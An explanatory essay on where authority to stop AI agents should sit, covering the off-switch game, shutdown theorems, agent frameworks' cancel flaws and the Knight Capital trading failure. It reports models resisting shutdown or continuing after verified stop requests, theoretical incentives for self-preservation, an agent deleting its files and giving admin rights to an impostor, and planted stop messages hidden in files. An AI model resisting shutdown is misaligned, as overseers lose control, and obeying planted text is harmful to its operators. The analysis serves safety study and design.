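# Where the authority to stop AI agents should sit: model, operator or infrastructure

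## What it means to stop an agent, and who can do it

An AI agent is a language model that a program connects to tools and accounts, so that the model's outputs become actions. For example, an agent with access to a bank account can pay a bill, whereas a chatbot can only explain how to pay it. When an agent does something harmful or unwanted, there are three ways it can be stopped. The model may stop by itself, because training has made it likely to refuse, pause or accept shutdown. The person or firm running the agent may switch it off. Finally, the agent may be cut off by a company whose service it depends on, such as a seller of model access, a cloud host, an exchange or a payment system.

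Who should have the authority to stop an AI agent became a pressing question in 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The popular answer is a "kill switch", a control outside the model that halts an agent or cuts off its access. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a September 2026 article for *Scientific American*, Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, who thinks the phrase still describes an aspiration because AI has nothing like the one big switch that shuts off every machine in a factory.

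### One invoice, from the model to the bank

Suppose a firm has an agent that pays its suppliers. The firm's program sends the model the text of an invoice and a list of permitted operations, such as looking up a supplier or ordering a transfer. The model responds with structured text requesting a payment of a specific amount to a specific account. No money has moved yet. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tells customers in its documentation, "The model never runs anything on its own." The customer's code carries out the request, or in some cases Anthropic's servers do.

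The program is ordinary software. It reads the request and calls the bank's payment interface, which is the tool in this example. It presents a credential, such as a password, key or token, that lets it use the firm's account. The bank checks the credential, accepts the order and moves the money. The firm's ledger gains an entry, and the supplier may get an email.

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) argues that this division of labour makes a halt possible whatever the model produces. A model's written refusal to shut down has no effect until the program executes it, and someone can stop the program by conventional means, by revoking its credential, closing the account or cutting the connection. That seems right, but an agent with broad permissions might use them to obtain a second credential or start another copy of the program, and whoever is stopping it would then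 have to find those too.

Suppose the invoice is a forgery, and a clerk notices just after the model has produced its request. If the model stops generating, no new requests follow, but the program still has this one and may carry it out. The clerk could press "cancel" in the program instead, but that may not work either. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the pause, cancel and timeout functions of six open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The tests used small scripted programs with no model, and wrote a log entry instead of making a payment. In all six frameworks, an action could still take effect after the program had reported the run as cancelled.

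Approval steps had a similar flaw. Five of the six frameworks can pause for a human decision before a sensitive action, but in all five the pause held back only its own branch of the work, so another action scheduled for the same step went ahead while the human was still deciding. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph and found that all 577 parallel actions in the same step as the approval request ran before the decision, while none of the 331 due in later steps did. When LangGraph resumed, it also reran the paused step from the beginning, so a payment made earlier in that step would go out twice.

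These tests show what the software permits but don't measure how often it goes wrong. On a more natural set of customer-service tasks, models issued their changes one at a time and the gap caused no failures. Khan's remedy was to route every outside action through a separate gate. This blocked all the failures in the tests, provided that no action could bypass the gate.

Revoking the credential is a firmer measure, since the bank will then reject new orders. As Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, it does not cancel an order the bank already has. If the connection timed out, the firm may not know whether the bank paid. Retrying risks paying twice. Revoking the credential prevents a retry, but the firm still won't know whether the original payment went through until somebody asks the bank. Services can guard against duplicates by giving each order an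 identifier that stays the same across attempts. Agents weaken this protection because, after a timeout, an agent may re-plan and split the sum or switch to another tool, so the new attempt no longer matches the old identifier.

The agent may also have passed some invoices to helper agents with their own credentials. The legal scholar Noam Kolt has observed that stopping an agent may require intervening on each of its sub-agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) takes up this point and proposes a form of revocation that invalidates every credential derived from the original one. Without something like this, the helpers keep paying invoices after the clerk stops the main agent.

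### Six sites and three layers

Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt a running agent. The firm in the example controls some of them, and the rest are controlled by companies it may never have dealt with.

| Site | Who typically controls it | What a halt there achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | The model generates nothing further | The program may carry out instructions already issued |
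| Interfaces to tools and services | The firm running the agent | The program loses access to a tool, such as the bank | The program may retry, substitute another tool or take another route |
| The program's server | The firm, or its cloud host | The program stops running | The program can start again elsewhere; the model still serves other callers |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The model answers no requests | The program keeps running, with its tool calls already issued |
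| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | The system loses access to processors | Chips already sold: export controls govern their acquisition, not their operation |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | The local equipment goes dark | Effects elsewhere remain, and the logs may be corrupt |

Perez offers this as a sketch, and the rows are not in order of shutdown. There are other places to intervene, such as the shared software repository that the agents used to communicate in the Hugging Face intrusion.

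None of these halts undoes what the agent has already done outside its own program. The forger keeps the money unless the bank can recover it, the confirmation email stays in someone's inbox, and the false entry stays in the ledger even though the ledger belongs to the firm. Repairing the damage is a separate job, often done by different people. Perez therefore wants the law to delay the final effect of some actions, for example by holding a transfer for an interval before settlement, so that a stop can still prevent that effect.

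The ways to stop an agent fall into three layers, according to who or what stops it. A model-level stop depends on the model's trained disposition to refuse, pause or accept shutdown. Nobody outside the model has to act, unlike when the provider switches off the model's output (the top row of the table). The operator, here the firm, is the person or organisation that runs the agent and sets its task, permissions and accounts. An infrastructure provider is any party whose service the agent needs to run or act, including the seller of model access, the cloud host and the bank, and further down, the chip maker and the power company.

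One company can occupy several of these positions. Anthropic shapes Claude's disposition to stop by training it, provides infrastructure when it sells access to the model, and acts as an operator when it runs Claude agents for its own work. A company can also hold more than one position within a single task. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes tools that run in the customer's application from tools, such as web search, that run on Anthropic's infrastructure, so for a web search Anthropic controls both the model and the tool.

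When the same company runs the agent and supplies the model, this overlap can remove a check. If the invoice firm hesitates to stop its agent, the seller of model access can still suspend the firm's account. But if a laboratory running its own model on its own servers hesitates, there is no separate seller to suspend its access.

A stop at any layer can be limited or drastic. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts kill switches into intervention levels, from hardware and physical infrastructure to software and networks. Each level has one or more owners with technical control of the switch, who can use it narrowly or broadly. An infrastructure owner can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and a network owner can block one address or cut the connections among many. In the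 invoice case, the bank could hold a single transfer, freeze the firm's account or close the bank's payment interface to everybody.

The blunter the action, the more it harms users and systems that were not at fault. Feldgoise and colleagues would therefore have officials look for the least disruptive mechanism that will halt the incident. To do that, officials need to know where the incident originates, who owns the relevant mechanism, how to reach that owner and how to verify the result. If an agent has escaped without its deployer's knowledge, a narrow stop is difficult because nobody knows where the agent is running. A broader and more disruptive stop may then be justified.

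### Authority, capacity and trigger

Stop authority is the recognised right to order a halt, and stop capacity is the technical ability to carry one out. A halt also needs a trigger, which is the evidence or threshold that sets it off. In the invoice firm, these could easily lie with three different people: the finance director who is entitled to suspend payments, the administrator who can revoke the token, and the clerk who spots the forgery. Perez sees the same separation on a larger scale, where the party with legal authority over an agent may have no technical means of halting it, the party best placed to see the danger may have neither the authority nor the means, and the party that profits from the agent may have little wish to stop it.

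Other industries have also had to connect the people who see a hazard to the people who can act on it. After a 2012 fire at a Chevron refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refinery employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

It is harder to specify when to revoke an agent's access than an employee's. When an employee leaves a firm, the firm generally knows when to close the account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists many events that should lead to revoking an agent's access, including the end of the task, a change of prompt or model, a leaked credential, tampering with the agent's memory and an abnormal pattern of calls. An agent can also drift across a line without any such event, through a series of steps that each look sensible. This problem may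 be more tractable than it sounds. Perez cites an experiment in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average nearly four steps before they occurred, though somebody still has to decide how to respond to the warning.

A stop may not happen even when authority, capacity and trigger are all in place. Perez gives the example of a man who became trapped at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked button beside them, and he died ten days later. The escalator is still the easy case for design, because the hazard is visible, anyone may press the button and an immediate stop is generally safe. Halting a chemical plant abruptly can cause the release that its operators fear, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Trained staff and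 automatic systems therefore shut the plant down in a set order to reach a safe state, in which the halted system does no further harm and people can restart or repair it. Agents can resemble either system. One that only drafts replies can stop at any moment, but if the invoice agent stops halfway through a batch, the ledger may show payments the bank never received.

### How a stop can fail

A layer that stops agents reliably in ordinary conditions may still fail when it matters. Three tests bring out the differences.

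The first is misalignment, or whether the layer still works when the agent pursues goals its operator does not share and perhaps acts against the halt. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes the usual precaution, which is to put the switch in a separate control system outside the model's reasoning loop, where the agent cannot override or disable it. Location also matters. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that a local cut-off is probably trivial, a matter of unplugging a cable, but that a global one would be almost impossible.

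Error is a separate test, because a stop can fail even when the agent is obedient. Someone can set a permission wrongly, misread an alarm or trust the wrong message. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's. The agent failed to check who was asking, and being more willing to stop would have made things worse.

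Competitive pressure, or any other loss that stopping would cause, can also discourage whoever holds the switch from using it. "The incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch," Vermeer told Hall, adding that this applied even where one is trivial to build. Stopping the agent could leave the invoice firm's suppliers waiting for payment, and the seller of model access could lose a customer.

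The risk of stopping an agent by mistake counts against all three. TechTarget notes that rapid containment can disrupt legitimate agent work, and any arrangement that makes stopping easier will tend to reduce missed stops but increase mistaken ones. Washington's transit authority faced this choice with its escalators. For years it did not publicise the stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and injure riders. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

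## Relying on the agent to stop itself: the off-switch game and the shutdown experiments

A model-level stop can work without a clerk spotting the forged invoice or an administrator revoking a token, but it depends on the model stopping when it should, even with half the batch unpaid. Theorists have asked what properties a system with a goal would need to accept being stopped. Experimenters have interrupted models mid-task and counted how many stopped.

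### Why a system with a goal may resist

A robot might rank its options solely by how likely each one is to get its owner a cup of coffee. If the owner might switch it off on its way to the kitchen, disabling the switch makes the coffee more likely to arrive, so the robot ranks that option higher even without a survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, and in 2008 the researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that self-preservation would be a subgoal of most objectives. If so, developers have to deliberately add corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown from those entitled to order it.

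In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks this argument is too hasty because an agent may have many goals. If one of them is to respect people's wishes, avoiding shutdown could serve some of its goals and damage others, so whether it resists depends on how it weighs them. But even an agent whose only goal is to serve someone's wishes can have a reason to disable its off switch, as a simple game-theory model shows.

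### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It aims only to maximize the human's payoff, but only the human knows U. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act without consulting the human, which yields U, whether positive or negative. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it, which yields U, or switch the robot off, which yields 0.

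Say the action is paying a batch of invoices. The robot's evidence suggests a 90% chance that the batch is genuine, in which case paying it is worth +10, and a 10% chance that it contains a forgery, in which case paying it is worth −20. A human who always judges correctly will pass the genuine batch and stop the forged one. The robot's choices then have these expected values:

- Act at once: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7
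- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait for the human: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Waiting is worth 2 more than acting, which is the expected loss that the human prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, if the human judges correctly, the robot never does worse by leaving the switch alone, and does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This matches a standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The switch is useful to the robot only because the human's use of it depends on U. If lightning had an even chance of cutting the power, whatever the batch contained, waiting would be worth 3.5, half the value of acting, and the robot would do better to protect itself.

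People make mistakes, however. Suppose the human errs at rate e, blocking a genuine batch or passing a forged one with that probability. Waiting is now worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × (−20) × e = 9 − 11e

This falls below 7 once e exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. A robot devoted entirely to the human's benefit would therefore bypass a human who is wrong one time in five. In this example, the robot would bypass the switch mostly because the human might stop it by mistake. Genuine batches wrongly blocked account for 9 of the 11 points in the formula, and forgeries wrongly passed account for the other 2.

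The robot tolerates less human error as it becomes more confident. If it puts the chance of a genuine batch at 99%, acting alone is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it stops asking once the human's error rate, e, reaches 2%. A robot that is certain will wait only for a human who never errs. This is a problem because people most need to be able to stop a robot when it is confidently wrong about what they want.

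The fixed error rate is a simplification, similar to the set-up in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), where the human is rational with some probability and otherwise picks the worse option. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) calls this set-up unrealistic. In the version Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed, the human errs mainly when little is at stake and nearly always stops a disaster, so the robot has more reason to wait when the possible harm is large.

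A robot is sometimes right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot unsure of everything, because a robot with more doubt than its evidence warrants cannot tell which actions are worth proposing. The resulting loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

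The way developers collect training data may make people look less reliable than they are. Companies commonly show a person two answers from a model and require a choice between them. Benavoli and colleagues point out that some pairs have no clear winner, because each answer is better in a different respect. Someone forced to choose may pick the first answer today and the second tomorrow. A system trained on those choices will infer that the person is erratic, in effect a higher e. If its estimate of what the person wants also has no uncertainty, it will avoid supervision. The researchers recommend letting people say they cannot rank the two answers.

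Even when the human never errs, an agent may have reason to act without asking if the two have different information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which a human asks an agent to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the agent knows which version the deletion code suits. Running new code on the old system crashes the computer. If the agent always asks first, the human's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, but this also blocks old code that would have worked. The pair can do better if the agent sometimes runs the code without asking.

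All of these results assume that the robot is trying to benefit the human. If it has a different goal, it learns nothing useful from the human's decision to press the switch, and the argument for waiting no longer applies. The game explains how a well-meaning system could come to resist shutdown, but it gives no assurance that a misaligned system would allow it.

### Learning, patience and priority

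An agent that learns by trial and error has another reason to avoid interruptions, because they become part of the experience it learns from. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which its owner wants done first. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it gets no reward for the trip. The robot learns that going out yields only 0.5 on average, which gives it more reason to stay in. A robot that could reach its own off button might learn to disable it in the same way.

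In Orseau and Armstrong's remedy, an interruption temporarily takes over the robot's choice of action, so that stopping seems to the robot like its own decision. The robot also needs a learning rule that interruptions do not distort. Q-learning, a common rule, already qualifies because it values each action by the best that could follow it, regardless of what the robot did next. Sarsa, another rule, learns from what the robot did next and needs a small change. In the long run, the robot behaves as if nobody will interrupt it again, so it has no reason to resist interruption. The proof requires that some early interruptions fail to take effect, because a robot that people always stop at the same point can never learn what lies beyond it.

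*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) considers agents that look ahead to a possible shutdown and can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. The paper's first theorem is that, under some conditions that seem mild, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and an agent that prefers to be shut down will try to cause it. "Prefers" here means only that the agent acts as if it ranked one outcome above another.

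The second theorem shows how hard it is to design a useful agent that has no preference about whether it is shut down. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. It gets a short run if somebody presses the shutdown button and a long run if nobody does, and it can discover between zero and five facts in either. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three, then to be consistent it must prefer a long run with four to a short run with three. It can therefore be indifferent about at most six of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and in the other 30 or more it has a preference about whether somebody presses the button.

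The third theorem concerns patience. A useful agent should be willing to give up 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step. Thornley shows that such an agent will also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering those 101. More patient agents will give up more to prevent shutdown. This is troubling because patience is much of what people want from an agent they leave to work unattended.

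Thorstad objects that the theorems leave out the moment when somebody asks the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat whatever it has found on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running in general and yet prefer to stop once a person has asked. The request also gives the agent information, since people seldom order an emergency halt without a reason. The objection seems fair for an agent that gives weight to human wishes, but it depends on the same conditions as the off-switch game. The agent must be unsure enough of its own judgement, and trust the human's enough, for the request to change its estimate.

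Thornley listed the conditions to find one that designers could break, and the most promising was the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Cullen and colleagues have since trained small agents in grid-based games to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, which the agents learned nearly perfectly. Thorstad objects to what the agents give up as a result. In one such game, pressing a button delays the shutdown and brings more coins within reach. An ordinary agent would press the button and collect more, but the trained agent chooses at random between the long run and the short one, however many coins the long run offers.

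Benavoli and colleagues ask what ranking of outcomes would make an agent always obey. Suppose obeying a stop order earns the agent a bonus of 100. It will stop if one batch of invoices worth 10 remains, but it will carry on if eleven remain. Enough unfinished work will outweigh any finite bonus. An infinite bonus does not help, because every obedient option then has the same infinite value and the agent can no longer tell a good batch from a bad one.

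Benavoli and colleagues propose ranking outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter counts only if the first letters match. The agent first compares its options by whether they follow the stop command, and considers the value of the task only to break ties. No amount of work can then outweigh the command. The rule also has to depend on whether the human has ordered a stop, so that the agent stays on otherwise. This is difficult to learn from examples. If the training data omit whether the human had ordered a stop, the agent learns a general tendency to shut down or to stay on, depending on which appears more often. The researchers would therefore build the rule in.

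They also explain why a rule to stop is better suited to absolute priority than most moral rules. "Do not kill", read strictly, could prevent a robot from ever driving a car, because driving always carries a small risk of killing someone. "Shut down when told" is clearer, provided someone or something else can take over, as a qualified pilot does when the autopilot goes off. To reach a safe state, the invoice agent would need something equivalent, such as a program that records which payments have gone through.

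A language model, though, has no ranking of outcomes that its developer can inspect and edit. Developers train it to obey, give it instructions and then have to test what it does.

### What models do when told to stop

The best-known tests were run by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group. According to Thorstad, thirteen models were given a list of maths problems and told partway through that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time, and went on to answer problems that the shutdown should have kept them from reaching.

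An explicit instruction to comply cut shutdown resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to shut down even if this interfered with its task brought the rate to 67%, and telling it to put shutdown above everything else brought the rate to 2%. Benavoli and colleagues note that most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally take precedence, than when it was in the user's message. An operator would naturally put a permanent rule about stopping in the system prompt.

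Thorstad doubts that we can infer much about catastrophic risk from these results. They come from a single kind of task in which carrying on harmed nobody, and once the instructions were clear, most of the remaining resistance came from one model. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. It also disappeared when they told the models they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. So the models may have been confused about which instruction came first rather than attached to staying on. Confusion is still a problem for an operator who has to rely on a model-level stop, because someone who sees money leaving the account may not think of the wording that works.

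More recent models mostly stop when asked, if they can confirm who is asking. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) ran 63,000 tests on seven models, each time inserting a request to stop into a recording of an agent doing software work and recording what the model did next. The recordings came from two standard sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents. The requests ranged from a bare "stop now" to an announcement that a production system had failed and needed the resources. In every test, the model could ask the surrounding program to check a digital signature showing whether the request came from its trusted operator.

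Overall, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of the SWE-bench tests, 3.6% of the Terminal-Bench tests and 1.4% of the SWE-chat tests, but the rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% on any set, while the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. Qwen also ignored 18.2% of the bare stop requests in the developer conversations, which are the kind of request an operator in a hurry is likely to type.

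Some models confirmed that a stop request was genuine and kept working anyway. In the developer conversations, 61% of the failures to stop came after a successful signature check. A common explanation was unfinished work. Kimi K3, for example, verified one request but postponed stopping because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". In another case, it was told that the token budget was nearly exhausted and ordered to stop, but it treated the request as a reason to hurry. A model's stated reason may not be the real cause, but these cases look much like that of the tempting eleventh batch of invoices.

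On the two benchmarks, most of the models that failed to stop issued the next command without refusing. Anyone monitoring only for refusals and requests for delay would have missed 83% of the failures on SWE-bench and 71% on Terminal-Bench.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The benchmark transcripts scored about 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1. The developer conversations scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave transcripts from real use. The developer conversations are therefore probably the better guide, and four of the seven models stopped every time in them.

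These results are encouraging, within limits. The tests began after the request to stop had arrived, so they could not detect an agent that would talk its operator out of sending one. The models were pursuing goals that users had given them, and an agent with a misaligned goal of its own might resist more. The tests also blocked the models' commands and counted a model as stopped if it agreed to stop, without checking that any running process had ended. The study does not cover the models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released since. In real use, some agents have ignored their owners' messages to stop.

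### Stopping for the wrong person

An agent that stops whenever anyone tells it to is easy to sabotage. The agent in the earlier example, which shut itself down and deleted its files for a stranger, had already caught that stranger once. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how a researcher playing the impostor first changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. The agent checked the user ID and detected the impersonation. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent had no record of the earlier conversation there, and it accepted the impostor as its owner.

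Biyani and colleagues measured both kinds of failure. They repeated their benchmark tests with unsigned requests that the models had no way to check. They also tested whether the models would correctly ignore a message that ordered an emergency halt but was hidden in the files and query results the models read while working. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Did not stop when asked, signature check available | Did not stop when asked, no check available | Stopped for a planted message, no check available |
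|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When the models had no way to check a stop request, those that stopped most readily for the user were generally the easiest to fool. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored the user's requests to stop, but it also obeyed 26 of the 32 planted messages. Fable 5 obeyed only one planted message, but it also carried on after nearly a quarter of the user's requests. Those failures to stop are hard to call disobedience, because an unsigned order to halt looks much like an attack. With only 32 planted messages per model, the exact ranking means little, but the gap between Gemini and Fable is too large to be due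 to chance.

A digital signature removes much of the ambiguity. The operator signs the order with a secret key, and software holding the matching public key can confirm who sent it. Orseau and Armstrong allowed for a "digitally signed message" as the trigger in 2016, because they wanted agents to be interruptible only in the ways their designers specified, and not by just anyone. But the clerk who notices the forged invoice now needs the key, or a fast way to reach whoever holds it, and anyone who steals the key can stop the agent.

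In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, the model still decided whether to check the signature and whether to obey. A firm could instead have the program check the signature and end the run without any input from the model. That would be more dependable, but the operator would then be stopping the agent, and the model's disposition would no longer matter.

Someone facing a stranger's hostile agent has no control over the program that runs it. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested whether such a person could stop the agent by posting text on a web page it visits. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, has 550 prompts that give an agent a harmful task, such as collecting personal data, and 250 harmless tasks for comparison. They tried four kinds of stop text, including a legal warning that cites computer-misuse laws. The texts worked only some of the time, and their success depended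 heavily on the underlying model. All four also stopped some agents doing harmless work. The test conditions favoured the texts, because every agent that had not already refused its task was shown the text, whereas a real agent might never open the page.

### What self-restraint can do that an outside switch cannot

A trained willingness to stop has the advantage of being present wherever the model runs. If the invoice agent starts a second copy of itself on a server that nobody at the firm knows about, the copy has the same willingness to stop because it runs on the same model.

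The model can also act before anyone outside notices a problem. If it reads a forged invoice before the clerk does and declines to order the payment, the bank has nothing to recall. Because the model halts only its own task, stopping usually does little harm to users and systems that were not at fault. An outsider who has to cut off a server or an account can seldom be so precise.

The same portability spreads defects. If a certain wording leads a model to carry on when it should stop, it will tend to do so in every copy and at every firm that uses it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, others can also remove its self-restraint. One of the agents in KILLBENCH ran on a version of Qwen whose safety training somebody had removed. Lee and colleagues chose it because it was the most popular such version on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

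Developers may also have reasons to accept agents that are less willing to be shut down. Customers pay for agents that work through long tasks without giving up, and Thornley's third theorem suggests that this kind of patience conflicts with a willingness to be shut down. Thornley worries that if researchers can make agents safe to shut down only by making them less useful, some developers will build the more useful ones instead.

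## Knight Capital, 2012: a firm that could not stop its own trading program

If a system does not stop by itself, its operator has to stop it. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, took about 45 minutes to stop one of its programs and lost more than $460 million. The program was ordinary software that passed customers' share orders on to exchanges. It had no goals and did not resist being switched off. Knight was an experienced firm that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares.

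### The function that lost count

In *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, traced the failure to a change Knight made to the program's code in 2005. The program, a router called SMARS, received a "parent" order, say to buy 1,000 shares, and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had bought them all. An older function in SMARS, Power Peg, relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the function when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter elsewhere in the code and did not retest Power Peg. After that, the function would send child orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

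Knight had accidentally disabled the counter, which was Power Peg's built-in way of stopping. Nobody noticed for seven years because nobody ran the function.

In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. The firm installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. On the missed server, the flag still switched on Power Peg.

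The first warnings came on the morning of 1 August, when Knight began handling orders for pre-market trading. Between about 8:01 and the market opening at 9:30, one of its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them.

At 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth began sending child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to SMARS. The faulty function received only 212 customer orders, but the router sent more than 4 million orders into the market while trying to fill them, according to an SEC press release (2013), or about 19,000 for each customer order. Knight traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up holding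 about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of them, and in the other 74 it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

### Forty-five minutes in a live market

Senior staff saw the problem almost at once. Trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order went into a holding account, the "33 Account", and a large position began to build up there when the market opened. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but its software did not enforce it. The firm's main risk monitor, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened and had no connection to order entry, so it could not block orders. It also gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. In heavy trading its figures fell behind and became inaccurate.

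The exchange noticed too. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced) reported that its chief executive, Duncan Niederauer, said it had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening. A *Wall Street Journal* report, quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), put the first call at about 9:35.

Knight's staff could not quickly tell which program was responsible, because the 33 Account collected positions from several sources. They searched eight sets of software before they found the cause, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*. The router stayed connected to the market while they looked. They tried undoing the latest change, a sensible first move with most software faults, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This left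 the old function in place on those servers, and the flag on incoming orders now switched it on there too.

It remains unclear who finally stopped the trading. The SEC wrote that Knight stopped sending the orders, but the *Journal*'s unnamed sources said the exchange called several times before deciding to shut the firm off.

Traders at other firms were baffled by the delay, because firms like Knight typically had a single command that halted trading. It is uncertain whether Knight had one that would have worked on its router, SMARS. The SEC found that the firm had no procedures for halting the router when it behaved abnormally and had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. One of Knight's trading groups had a control that automatically shut down certain strategies when their profits and losses went outside set limits, but the firm had not put such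 a control on the router.

Stopping the router would not have undone the trades it had already made. The exchange cancelled only trades priced at least 30% away from the day's opening price, which applied to six of the 140 stocks it reviewed. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading, so some other investors paid more or received less than they otherwise would have, and others did better. In a statement reported by the law firm CMS (2012), the SEC's chair noted that the damage could have been greater without circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading when prices move too far and which halted some of the affected stocks.

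### What each minute cost

The cost of a runaway system depends on how fast it loses money and how long it runs. The running time has three parts:

loss before a stop = rate of loss × (time to detect + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect)

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute. If the loss had built up evenly, earlier stops would have had these results:

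| Stop complete after | Loss | Saved |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes (what happened) | $460 million | – |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million |
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million |
| 20 seconds | $3.4 million | $457 million |
| 1 second | $0.2 million | nearly all |

The last two rows are realistic for an automatic stop. Knight built up $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second. If the firm had connected the 33 Account's $2 million limit to order entry, the router would have reached it in less than a second. A limit that tight might have interrupted trading on ordinary days, since the account held leftover positions from several systems. But even a $50 million limit would have stopped the router after about 20 seconds.

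Knight's actual loss built up unevenly. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues found that trading volume across the whole exchange was only 12% above normal in the first minute but six times normal at its peak, at 9:58. Knight was therefore probably losing money more slowly at the start, and a five-minute stop would have saved more than the table shows. The final loss also depended on the price Knight could get for the shares afterwards. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy them at a discount, and a smaller holding would probably have been easier to sell.

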